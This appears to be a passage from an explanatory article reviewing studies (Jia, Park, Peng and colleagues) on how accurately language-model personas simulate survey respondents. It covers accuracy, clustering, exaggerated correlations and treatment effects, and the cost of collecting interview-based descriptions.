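Giving the model years of past answers as well as background variables raised exact matches by 2.4 points. The distribution of answers improved more, but most of that improvement also came from the background variables. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

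Jia and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of whether the personas answered correctly was how much people's real answers to a question varied. The personas did best on questions that nearly everyone answers alike and for people who gave common answers. Always guessing the most common answer would also do best in those cases, but Jia and colleagues didn't compare the personas with that method. When they sorted real and simulated respondents into clusters by their answers, the two sets of clusters agreed hardly more often than chance in nearly every case. A market researcher who used such personas to divide customers into types would probably find types that don't exist among real customers.

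Richer descriptions make more difference to the statistics of a whole sample. In Park and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 when the model had only demographics and 0.38 when it had interviews and survey answers. The fuller descriptions therefore removed more than half of the excess correlation, the kind of exaggeration that demographic accentuation measures. They also raised the spread of answers from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread. The study then compared each simulation with its own person and with a simulation given no information. The demographic version agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with the uninformed simulation 75 per cent of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent.

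The averages improved too, though they were inaccurate to begin with. Peng and colleagues point out that their twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error to expect from surveying ten people. In Park's study, the same kind of error fell from 0.31 with demographics to 0.16 with interviews and surveys, which by the same reasoning is like surveying about 40 people instead of about ten.

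Two faults remained even with the longer descriptions. In the economic games, simulated people still chose the option that earned the most money more often than real people did, and fine-tuning didn't correct this. In the five experiments, the model typically exaggerated the treatment effect by a factor of 8.2 when given demographics and 4.9 when given interviews and surveys. A researcher who used these exaggerated effects to plan a real experiment would recruit far too few participants.

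Collecting the descriptions is also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They think this is worthwhile if researchers ask the same simulated people many questions and the interview covers the subject of those questions. For example, they suggest that an interview about fashion would help little in predicting someone's views on exercise.
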